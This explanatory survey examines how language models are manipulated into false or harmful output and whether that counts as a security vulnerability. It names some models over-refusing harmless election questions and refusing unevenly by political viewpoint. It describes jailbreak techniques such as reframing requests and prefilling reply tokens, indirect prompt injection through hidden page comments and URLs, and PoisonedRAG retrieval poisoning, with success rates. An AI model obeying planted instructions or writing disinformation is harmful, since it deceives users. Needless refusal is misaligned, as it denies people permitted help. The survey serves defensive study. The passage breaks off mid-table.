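# False and harmful output from manipulated language models: how it is caused, how it is measured, and whether it is a security vulnerability

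## Who manipulates the model, who is harmed, and what security means here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT around these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in daily life. Some of what chatbots write is false, and some of it helps one person to harm another. Such output is often unintended, but people can also cause it on purpose by wording a request in a certain way, planting text where the model will read it, or tampering with the data the model learns from.

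Researchers disagree about whether manipulating a chatbot into stating falsehoods is a computer security problem. Some consider a chatbot that an outsider can manipulate this way to have a vulnerability, as a web browser can. Others treat the falsehoods as bad content for the people who run filters and write usage rules to handle. Both groups are describing the same events, so it helps to know first how a model produces an answer and where an outsider can influence it.

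### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

To build a language model, developers gather text from across the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and pre-train the model on the rest. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and when the prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. After weeks or months, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any style. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data to make the best use of its computing power. Nobody reads through that much text, and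 much of it comes from public sources, so anyone who can write to one of those sources has a chance to manipulate the model through its training data.

A base model learns harmful abilities along with useful ones. Developers therefore adjust its behaviour in post-training, by training it on examples of good answers and by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It curbs harmful abilities but does not reliably remove them, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can try to bring them back.

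Developers then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A product may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The company that runs the chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before each conversation, such as "Be a helpful financial assistant" or "Keep it short." Many products also use retrieval, in which the software searches the web or a private collection of documents and copies what it finds into the model's input, so that the answer can draw on material that wasn't in the training data.

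When someone asks whether the tap water in their town is safe, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the question and the fetched pages into one long input, and the model generates its answer from all of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks these inputs by authority. OpenAI's own instructions come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. A fetched page has no authority unless someone higher up gives it some. The application labels who wrote what, so a web page's author cannot simply claim a higher rank. But the model has to learn in training to respect the ranking, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

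Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. They also sort attackers by what they can access. Some can only query the model, as any ordinary user can. Others control a resource, such as a web page or a document, that the system will fetch. Others have put material into the training data. Others control the model itself, as anyone does who downloads a model with published weights, and can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

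### False, deceptive and harmful output

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. This definition lets us call a model's output misinformation without settling what, if anything, the model intends. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The intent belongs to a person, so the same statement can change category when someone else repeats it. For example, a man who invents a story about a poisoned reservoir to deceive people spreads disinformation, but a neighbour who believes the story and repeats it spreads only misinformation.

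Malicious content is output that serves to harm someone, such as a phishing message (one that poses as a trusted sender to get at a password), a stream of abuse, or harmful code. It need not be false, since a working virus makes no claims, but some output is both malicious and false. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, contains an example in which an attacker manipulates a company's support assistant through doctored help pages or crafted prompts. The assistant then falsely warns a customer that they must verify their account again, with a link to the attacker's phishing page. The paper classifies this as misinformation, but it also fits the definition of malicious content.

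### What security protects

NIST's glossary, which takes its wording from US federal law, defines information security as protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The purpose is to secure confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* (2024), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source software security, explains each of these properties.

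Confidentiality means that restrictions on who may see information hold. At a water company, for example, strangers cannot read customers' bills. Availability means that people can get information reliably and on time, so the company's website still loads on the day a main bursts. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. It includes authenticity, so the test results on the site are the ones the laboratory issued.

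The list does not include truth. If a technician at the laboratory misreads an instrument and enters the wrong figure, the record is false but still has integrity. If an intruder later happens to replace that figure with the right one, the change violates the record's integrity even though it makes the record true.

With a language model, the protected information is less obvious. It could be the weights, the system prompt, the fetched pages or the answer. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation more broadly, as an attacker interfering with a system so that it fails at its intended task and produces output that suits the attacker. Under that definition, an attacker can violate integrity without altering any stored record. Much of the dispute comes from the difference between these two definitions.

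Security specialists judge a system's security against a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can access and how much they know about how the system works internally. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who means harm, and a vulnerability, which is roughly a weakness the adversary can exploit (the official definitions are more exacting). A threat model requires an adversary, so the cause of a false statement can matter as much as the statement itself.

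### One false claim, four causes

Suppose a town's tap water is clean, but a chatbot outputs a statement that it is contaminated. This could have happened in any of these ways.

| Case | Attacker | Victim | What the attacker altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Residents who later read the text | Nothing stored; the user only worded a message so as to defeat a refusal |
| Planted page | A stranger to the conversation | The user who asked | The material that the system fetches |
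| Poisoned training data | Someone who tampered with the training text | Any user who asks about the town | The training data and, through them, the weights |
| Plain error | Nobody | The user who asked | Nothing |

In a **jailbreak**, a user gets the model to write an invented health scare even though the developer trained it to refuse. The user is not deceived, because they wanted the text and know that the water is clean. The harm begins only when they post the notice and residents believe it, and they could have written it by hand. The jailbreak leaves the weights and the system prompt unchanged, and the user types only into the input box that the company provides. However, it bypasses a restriction that the developer placed on the output, so one can count the developer as a second victim.

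**Planted page.** A stranger publishes a page about the contaminated water. When a resident asks the chatbot about the water, the system fetches the page and the model repeats its claim. An older Microsoft post on attacks against AI guardrails separates this "poisoned content" from malicious prompts by the role of the user, who here has good intentions and has asked for something harmless. The page may contain a command that the model carries out even though it should treat the page only as data, which is prompt injection. (Microsoft also calls a jailbreak "direct prompt injection", which blurs the line between two different attackers.) Or the page may contain no command and simply state the falsehood as fact, which the model then uses as evidence for its answer. This second method is called retrieval poisoning.

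This case is awkward because a stranger who puts up their own website has changed nothing that belongs to anyone else. If the stranger had instead broken into the water company's website and rewritten its notice, everyone would recognise an intrusion, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

**Poisoned training data.** *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes poisoning as an attack in which someone modifies part of the training process to make the model behave maliciously. Here, the attacker adds documents to the training text claiming that the town's water is contaminated. The finished model then repeats the claim without fetching a web page, and nothing in the conversation looks unusual. The attacker may have done this months earlier and does not need to interact with any user. An operator can improve the next answer by blocking a planted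 web page, but removing poisoned documents does not remove the falsehood from the weights of a model already trained on them.

In a **plain error**, the user asks an ordinary question and the model generates a fluent, false reply, though nobody has planted anything or tricked anyone. The model may have made the mistake because its training text mentioned another town with a similar name.

### Why the plain error matters

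Language models ordinarily make errors of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, states that most experts think AI systems cannot yet produce text free of false statements with very high reliability. Such errors have become less common, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, but they still occur.

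A resident who reads the claim on a screen cannot tell whether it came from a plain error, a planted page or poisoned training data, because the words are the same. The harm is also the same if the resident panics or stops drinking the water. A false and harmful output therefore does not show by itself that security has failed, unless every mistake counts as a security failure. Anyone who wants to treat the manipulated cases differently has to base the distinction on what caused the output.

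Lin and colleagues use intent to separate safety, which covers unintended harm, from security, which covers deliberate attacks. In two examples that resemble the water story, wrong medical advice caused by gaps in a model's training data is a safety problem, while disinformation that an attacker produces by forcing a model past its filters is a security problem. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar boundary by excluding inaccuracy that occurs without adversarial use from their classification.

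The boundary matters in practice because an adversary, unlike noise, adapts to the defence. Lin and colleagues explain this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again from what he received, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong on the way. This fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her altered version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

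The same goes for the chatbot. Its ordinary mistakes could concern any town, and a test on a large sample of questions gives a fair idea of how often they occur. An attacker chooses the town and may also choose the time, such as the week before a vote on the water company's contract, so a low average error rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attack.

Still, the boundary is not sharp. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a flaw that arose innocently, such as a predictable bias. There are also cases in between. Suppose a local blogger misreads a laboratory report and publishes the mistake, and the chatbot fetches the blog and repeats it. The chatbot goes through the same steps as it does with the planted page, even though there is no attacker.

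People who work on the subject disagree about which of the four cases are security failures, even when the case is a jailbreak. Microsoft wrote that one jailbreak, discovered by its own researchers, defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the AI system itself. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, counts jailbreaking as damage to integrity. Vassilev and colleagues put it in a separate category, misuse. Which cases count as failures depends on whether the test is that the output was false, that somebody meant it to be false, or that somebody altered something they had no authority to alter.

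## When the user is the attacker: jailbreaks that yield disinformation and malicious text

A user who wants a chatbot to write a false scare story about a town's water has to get past the model's safety training. This training makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble harmful examples from its training, but it does not add a rule that checks each request against a list of banned topics. A jailbreak uses the model's other learned tendencies, such as following instructions and continuing a text in the way it began, to counteract its tendency to refuse.

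### Why safety training leaves gaps

Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and they penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can therefore add harmless-looking instructions to a harmful request, about the form of the reply or its purpose. These make the model more likely to comply, so it may answer a request it would otherwise have refused. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a request that claims an educational or research purpose.

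The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of safety examples, so it can understand and answer requests phrased unlike anything in that set. This explanation also predicts that disguises a model withstands one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination lies further from anything in the safety data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports support for this prediction.

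As a defence, training on more safety examples, in more languages and styles, should narrow the gap in coverage, but it does not remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Both explanations for jailbreaks are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them the prominent explanation but says the specific reasons safeguards fail remain "insufficiently understood".

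### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a more specific weakness. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma. About 96% of each model's replies opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

They then took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin with an apology and the words "I cannot". This cut the share of instructions that produced harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model can evidently continue a refusal, since text that begins with an apology seldom goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

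To see whether this happens in practice, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions assigned to each next token in harmful answers. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

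The chance of a harmful reply is a product:

P(whole reply) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, and the model passes any test made up of ordinary harmful requests, even though the second factor may still be close to one. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

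Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies do not write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. When the model is trained with rewards for its own replies, it nearly always opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful continuations that would lower its reward.

As a remedy, they trained the model further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer starts and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The gain was smaller against an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. Its success rate on the same benchmark fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The retrained model was almost as useful as before, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference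 model, down from 51.8%.

Someone who controls the weights can still undo this. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original Llama model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the version with deeper training was also vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Llama-2 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but researchers are still working on making refusal training hold beyond the start of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over a whole reply. It kept most of that advantage between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect.

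*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's internal state carries information about harm even while the model is producing a harmful answer. This signal is clearest when researchers insert, mid-reply, the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and it becomes clearer as the reply goes on. On this evidence, the problem is more that the information does not steer the next word than that the model lacks it.

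### Tests of disinformation itself

*How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation* (2025), by Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, describes a jailbreak that produced political disinformation. They asked a commercial model for disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. When they presented the same request as a harmless marketing simulation, the model wrote a campaign that falsely described the Labor Party's pension policy as a "quasi inheritance tax". The campaign included posts for different platforms, hashtags and ideas for images.

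Tian and Rizoiu attribute the result to shallow refusals and argue that the model isn't truly aware of what is harmful. Their example fits the two causes in *Jailbroken* at least as well, because the new wording both appeals to helpfulness and looks unlike a typical harmful request. The claim about awareness is also hard to reconcile with the internal signals in *Any-Depth Alignment*. The demonstration is thin evidence because UTS names none of the models, gives no success rates and says the experiments have not yet been published in a peer-reviewed journal.

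Larger studies measured how often models comply, and in two of them the models often did not refuse. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) used 2,200 malicious prompts written for a fictional disinformation operation in the United Kingdom. Some sought false information about when and where to vote in a particular area, and others invented accusations against members of parliament. The prompts covered every stage of a campaign: news articles, fake social media accounts, their posts and replies to those posts. The researchers used no jailbreaks, yet most of the 13 models broadly complied.

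The few models that refused to write disinformation also refused harmless questions about elections, of which the study included 50. They were more likely to refuse when the prompt asked for a right-wing point of view. So a refusal did not reliably mean that the model had distinguished disinformation from ordinary politics, and some refusals may have been reactions to the subject.

Shalan, Ernst and Hopfgartner of the University of Koblenz compared plain requests with jailbreaks in *Generating and Analyzing Tweet-Style Disinformation with LLMs* (2025). They took 24 false claims about health and politics from fact-checkers and tested each on three models, using a plain request and three kinds of jailbreak, which gave 288 responses. Of these, 68.4% supported the false claim without any warning and 25% were refusals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced disinformation about as often as it refused,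 at 49% each, while the open model Vicuna supported the false claim in 92.7% of its responses, including those with a disclaimer.

Plain requests worked about as well as the best jailbreak, so for many of these claims a jailbreak was unnecessary. One researcher labelled all the responses and nobody else checked them, so small differences between techniques are unreliable. The success rate for plain requests is too high for labelling errors to explain.

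Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, used GPT-3.5 to write queries meant to draw health misinformation out of other models. The queries covered a supposed link between COVID-19 vaccines and mpox, the safety of colloidal silver, and the claim that the pandemic was a hoax. When a query failed, they returned it to GPT-3.5 and asked for a new batch. They ran each of the resulting 109 queries three times against three models.

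| Target model | Share of responses containing explicit misinformation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% |

Hussain and colleagues kept a query only if it had already drawn misinformation from a target model. The rates therefore measure how often working attacks succeed on other models and on repeat attempts, and a typical first attempt would succeed less often. The result still matters because reusing a working query saves an attacker effort and has a good chance of success on other models.

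Most of the models in these studies are now old. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, and Llama 3, the newest model that Williams and colleagues tested, came out in April 2024. Hussain and colleagues studied products available in late 2024. The best evidence on more recent models comes from *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and six open models. Newer models have replaced these too, but the tests came after several more years of safety work.

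The test consists of about 300,000 instructions in 22 languages, covering 34 countries and regions. Each asks the model to rewrite a real news article with invented details to serve a financial, political, social or psychological motive. The researchers tried each instruction unchanged, then with an opening line that called the task fake news, and then with five kinds of jailbreak. An attempt counted as a success if the model did not refuse, whether or not anyone would believe the reply.

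| Model | Openly called fake news | Instruction as it stood | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.2% | 51.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12.5% | 49.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 | 11.8% | 47.3% | 76.1% |

In both of the first two columns, the user asks for an article with deliberately invented facts. The models refuse about nine times in ten when the request is labeled "fake news", but only about half the time when it isn't. Their refusals seem to depend heavily on how openly the user labels the request, as one would expect if safety training had covered the obvious wording better than the task.

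Jailbreaks raised the success rate further, but on Kaneko and colleagues' harmfulness scale, all three models' articles scored highest for the few openly labelled requests that the models did not refuse. The paper's abstract states that defences are weaker for English and for American topics, but its results section states the opposite, so it is poor evidence on that point.

### Harmless questions with dangerous answers

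Developers openly forbid requests for phishing text. A filter can catch such a request when the user states its purpose. If the user hides the purpose, the finished message may still reveal it, because the text claims to come from a bank and asks for a password.

*Beyond Jailbreaks* (Zhou, Yang and Wang, 2025) examines a harder case, which it calls implicit harm. The question is innocent and a correct answer would be safe, but a wrong answer could hurt someone who acts on it. The paper's example is a person who asks whether they can fly by holding an umbrella. Neither the question nor an answer of "yes" with a plausible remark about lift contains a forbidden subject, so a filter could detect the danger only by determining that the answer is false.

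They wrote 413 such questions in 22 categories, including health, engineering and public safety, and made each a yes/no question so that nobody could dispute the correct answer. They wrote two versions of each question, one in which the harmful answer is "yes" and one in which it is "no". They then put each version into eight styles, including slang, text with typing errors, Chinese and German, for a total of 6,608 test items. Their attack, JailFlip, gets a model to reverse its answer.

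Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered between 81.1% and 93.8% of the items correctly when asked normally. When Zhou and colleagues added a request for a wrong but plausible answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 18.7% and Claude 3.7's from 86.6% to 55.1%, while Claude 3's fell only from 81.1% to 78.0%. With a stricter set of instructions, no model got more than 0.41% right.

This last score is near zero because the models followed instructions, not because they lost their knowledge. The strict instructions state the correct answer and require the opposite. A confused model would get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right. People also have legitimate reasons to ask for wrong answers, as a teacher does when writing a multiple-choice test.

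Unlike the original question, the attack openly asks for a false answer. That request would be visible to a filter that reads the whole input, and whoever typed it would know that the answer was wrong. The answer can harm someone only if one person gives the instruction and another asks the question. Zhou and colleagues propose such a case, in which an attacker alters the system prompt so that the chatbot gives other people false answers.

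Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) describes a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that tested models businesses can adapt through system-level instructions. The researchers could configure well-known chatbots to routinely answer health questions with false information and fake citations attributed to real medical journals. They evaluated five leading models, according to the University of South Australia (2025), one of the institutions involved.

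The attacker in that study is the person who sets up the chatbot, and the victim is the member of the public who asks it a question. The attacker can make the chatbot give false answers without breaking into anything, because OpenAI ranks instructions from an application's developer above those from its users.

### What defences catch and what they cost

Companies can respond by changing the model itself, adding filters around it, or watching the accounts that use it. Refusal training is the most direct method, and more of it does make models refuse more. But according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), standard training from human feedback compresses several qualities into a single reward, so improving one can worsen another. Adding more safety feedback therefore tends to make a model refuse too much and help too little.

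In the Koblenz study, for example, Shalan and colleagues also asked their three models to support 24 true claims, using the same prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most cautious with the false claims, refused 19.8% of the time. The two open models never refused and supported the true claims in more than 90% of their responses. However, three of the four prompt types were jailbreaks, so suspicious wording may have caused some of the refusals.

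A company can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers, separate programs that judge the text going in and coming out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system whose developers write a "constitution" listing harmful and acceptable categories of content, then use it to generate many artificial examples to train the classifiers. To cover a new threat, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

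An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it, so it can stop harmful text however the user disguised the request. This makes it useful against many of the disguises that defeat refusal training. An attacker may then try to have the model disguise its answer as well. The input classifier is meant to detect attempts to evade the output classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version for Anthropic's Claude models. To save computing power, a lightweight first check examines all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more capable classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the developers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and it increased computation by 3.5%. Some of those refusals would presumably have been correct, so the share of queries wrongly refused should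 be lower.

The developers also had testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful questions. Nobody found one that drew answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This result is strong but limited, because an attacker who got full answers to seven of the questions would not have counted. The test also measured success by detail, which makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, since they are useless without the crucial steps. That measure is less suitable for disinformation, because a false rumour can be effective with hardly any detail.

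### Why propaganda is harder to filter than weapons instructions

Disinformation is harder for a classifier to detect than instructions for making a weapon. Those instructions are dangerous whoever reads them, because of the materials and procedures they describe. A classifier can learn to recognise these, and few ordinary users need similar text. But a false post about a politician can have the same words and structure as honest campaign material, satire or a scene in a novel. The text does not show whether its author means to deceive anyone, and it may not show whether the claim is true.

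Facts are difficult to check in the cases where an attacker has most to gain. A filter needs current, local information to judge a message that announces a new polling date for one district. Hussain and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Gemini to look for health misinformation in 2,476 Reddit posts. In the samples they checked by hand, Gemini missed posts that referred to particular people, standards or details of a local budget.

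Of the 160 posts the same detector flagged, 20 turned out on inspection not to be misinformation. They included jokes, sarcastic remarks and people's accounts of how a medicine had affected them. These 20 false alarms were less than 1% of the innocent posts. But suppose a filter with the same error rate screened a million requests, of which 1,000 sought misinformation. Even if it caught all 1,000, it would also block more than 8,000 innocent requests, so about nine in ten of its refusals would be wrong. Anthropic's classifiers, by comparison, would refuse about 500 requests in a million altogether.

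Language models do not easily recognise fake articles they wrote themselves. Kaneko and colleagues gave nine models the fake articles they had written, along with the true originals, and asked which were false. GPT-5 did best, scoring 68.2 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect result scores 100. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal states of the six open models, which improved the results. For one DeepSeek model, the score rose from 62.0 to 82.6. A filter that uses those states might therefore do better than one that uses only the text. But the articles date from 2020 and 2021, and the models may have seen the true versions in training, so these scores may not hold for current news.

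Safety datasets also contain few examples of fake news. Kaneko and colleagues examined seven public datasets for safety training and testing, with 417,787 entries in total, and found that 0.33% concerned fake news, compared with 4.20% for toxic language and 3.87% for social bias. They conclude that developers have neglected the subject. More examples would probably help with requests that openly ask for fabrication. They would help less with a request for a persuasive post about a tax policy, because the developer would first have to decide which claims about the policy are misleading. A company that makes such decisions for millions of users takes sides in politics, and the uneven refusals that Williams and colleagues found show that a model can take sides without anyone having announced a policy.

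An account's behaviour may reveal more than any single post. One request for an angry comment about a local election is ordinary, but five hundred requests for the same comment in the voices of different invented residents suggest a campaign, even if each comment would pass a filter. A company can monitor accounts for such patterns and close the ones behind them, and Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI has described its efforts to identify and disrupt covert influence operations. It is hard to say how well this works, because a company can't count the operations it misses. A company also can't monitor people who run an open model on their own computers, and several of the models that complied with the election prompts were small enough to run that way.

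## When a third party plants the text: prompt injection, poisoned retrieval and altered memory

A stranger can plant text where an assistant's software will pick it up, so that the model's input contains the stranger's words as well as the user's question. The user might be a resident asking whether the town's tap water is safe. The resident means no harm and has typed nothing unusual, so a company that monitors accounts for signs of a disinformation campaign has no reason to suspect them. The planted text might be a command, a false claim or an entry in the assistant's memory, and a defence that stops one of these may not stop the others.

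### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A language model receives its instructions and the pages its software fetches as one input, and it tends to treat the pages as data only because it was trained to. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trace prompt injection to this lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data.

Developers can't solve this by making the model ignore all instructions in documents, because people often want an assistant to act on them. Someone may ask it to follow the steps in a manual, or to fill in a form using the instructions in an email. Whether the model should follow an instruction or only read it depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to infer from the same input that contains the instruction.

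Even a reliable boundary between instructions and data would not stop every planted page. A model that treats a page purely as data would not follow a planted instruction, such as a hidden line telling any AI system to report that the town's water is contaminated. But it may still repeat a planted claim, such as a plain statement that the water is contaminated, because the system fetched the page to use its contents.

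### From a hidden instruction to a false summary

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave early demonstrations of planted instructions. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in a comment in the page's code, where the browser wouldn't display them. When the user asked an ordinary question about the page, the software copied the comment into the model's input with the rest of the page, and the model followed the instructions.

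One planted instruction made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results. Another told it to convince the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. Bing Chat wrote the sales pitch itself, including a claim that the offer was valid only for a limited time. It could also put the phishing link behind harmless-looking words so that the user would not see the address.

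Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known kind of jailbreak. The same kind of text worked when it came from a web page, because Microsoft applied its check to what users typed and not to web pages.

These demonstrations proved that the attack was possible, but they give little evidence of how often it worked. Greshake and colleagues reported selected examples without success rates, and ran many of their tests on small applications that they had built and supplied with prepared content. The early 2023 version of Bing Chat is also a poor guide to current products.

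An attacker may not need to control the page. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to what appears to be a trusted news site, with instructions hidden at the end of the web address. When the analyst asks for a summary, the assistant's software includes the whole address in the model's input, and the resulting summary is misleading or incomplete. Checking the article for hidden text would not reveal the attack, because the instructions are in the link.

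### Planted instructions on the public web

Researchers have some idea of how common such instructions are on the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public archive of the web from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about the subject, so they checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

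Most of these instructions would not deceive a reader. The most common kind tells the model to output random numbers, which would only spoil a summary. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and another 3,000 to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations. One website had an instruction on 540 of its pages telling models to treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source. An instruction like this reinforces a planted claim by making the model give the page's statements more weight.

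Website owners had planted about 81% of the instructions in the web archive, and visitors had left fewer than 2%, in comments and posts. So for now the typical author is a site owner who dislikes AI crawlers, although a search for known phrases will miss instructions that an attacker words differently.

Google's researchers found a similar pattern in a separate scan. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, they used an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, and left out social media. SecurityWeek reports that they found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Google also got an overwhelming number of false alarms, many of them from research papers and security articles. Blocking every page that contains a suspicious phrase would therefore also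 block a lot of writing about security.

### What separating instructions from data achieves

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these instructions. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise web pages supplied in four formats. Models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

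Plain text removes clues about where a sentence came from, so an instruction hidden in a comment looks like another line of the article. If the software keeps the markup, the model can take into account that the line was in a comment.

These rates are low, but a rate of 1% would still mean about 100 altered summaries in every 10,000. The trials used instructions that Khodayari and colleagues had found on the web, most of them crude. An attacker who tested different wordings on a particular product before publishing one could succeed more often, so the results don't set an upper limit on the danger.

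Companies combine several measures against planted instructions, such as filtering known patterns and marking which text came from outside, but none claims to have solved the problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* also lists adversarial instructions in natural language among the unresolved challenges of web security.

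A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still repeat a false claim planted in a page it fetches. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in those pages, but retrieval would be useless if the model also ignored what they state as fact.

### How PoisonedRAG plants a claim

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, systematically studied planted claims in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from fetched documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few short texts to the collection that the system searches. The attacker can't see the rest of the collection and has no access to the model.

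To understand the attack, one has to know how such a system chooses its passages. A program called a retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then gives each passage a score:

score(question, passage) = f(question) · g(passage)

Here f and g are the conversions, and the dot means the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The system passes the highest-scoring passages to the model, five in the standard set-up of Zou and colleagues.

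A planted text therefore has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to be among those five, or the model never receives it (the **retrieval condition**), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the **generation condition**). These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question scores high but offers no answer, while a text that asserts the false answer may resemble the question too little to be retrieved.

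Zou and colleagues resolved the conflict by building each text from two parts. One part asserts the false answer in about 30 words. A language model wrote this part, taking two or three attempts on average. The other part raises the retriever's score for the text. When the retriever was unknown, they used the question itself for this part, because no other text resembles the question as closely.

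They tested what each part contributes by leaving the other out. On a question set called Natural Questions, planted texts containing only the question filled all five places but produced the chosen false answer only 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false statement filled 48% of the places and produced that answer 69% of the time. Texts with both parts filled 96% of the places and produced it 97% of the time.

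The result for the false statement alone matters most for misinformation in general, because a propagandist or a mistaken blogger might write the same kind of text, a fluent falsehood on the right subject with no trick added. On the two other question sets, the false statement alone succeeded 57% and 100% of the time.

The full attack used five planted texts per question and 100 questions from each set. Against Google's PaLM 2 model, it achieved these results:

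| Question set | Passages in the collection | Correct answers without the attack | Chosen false answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
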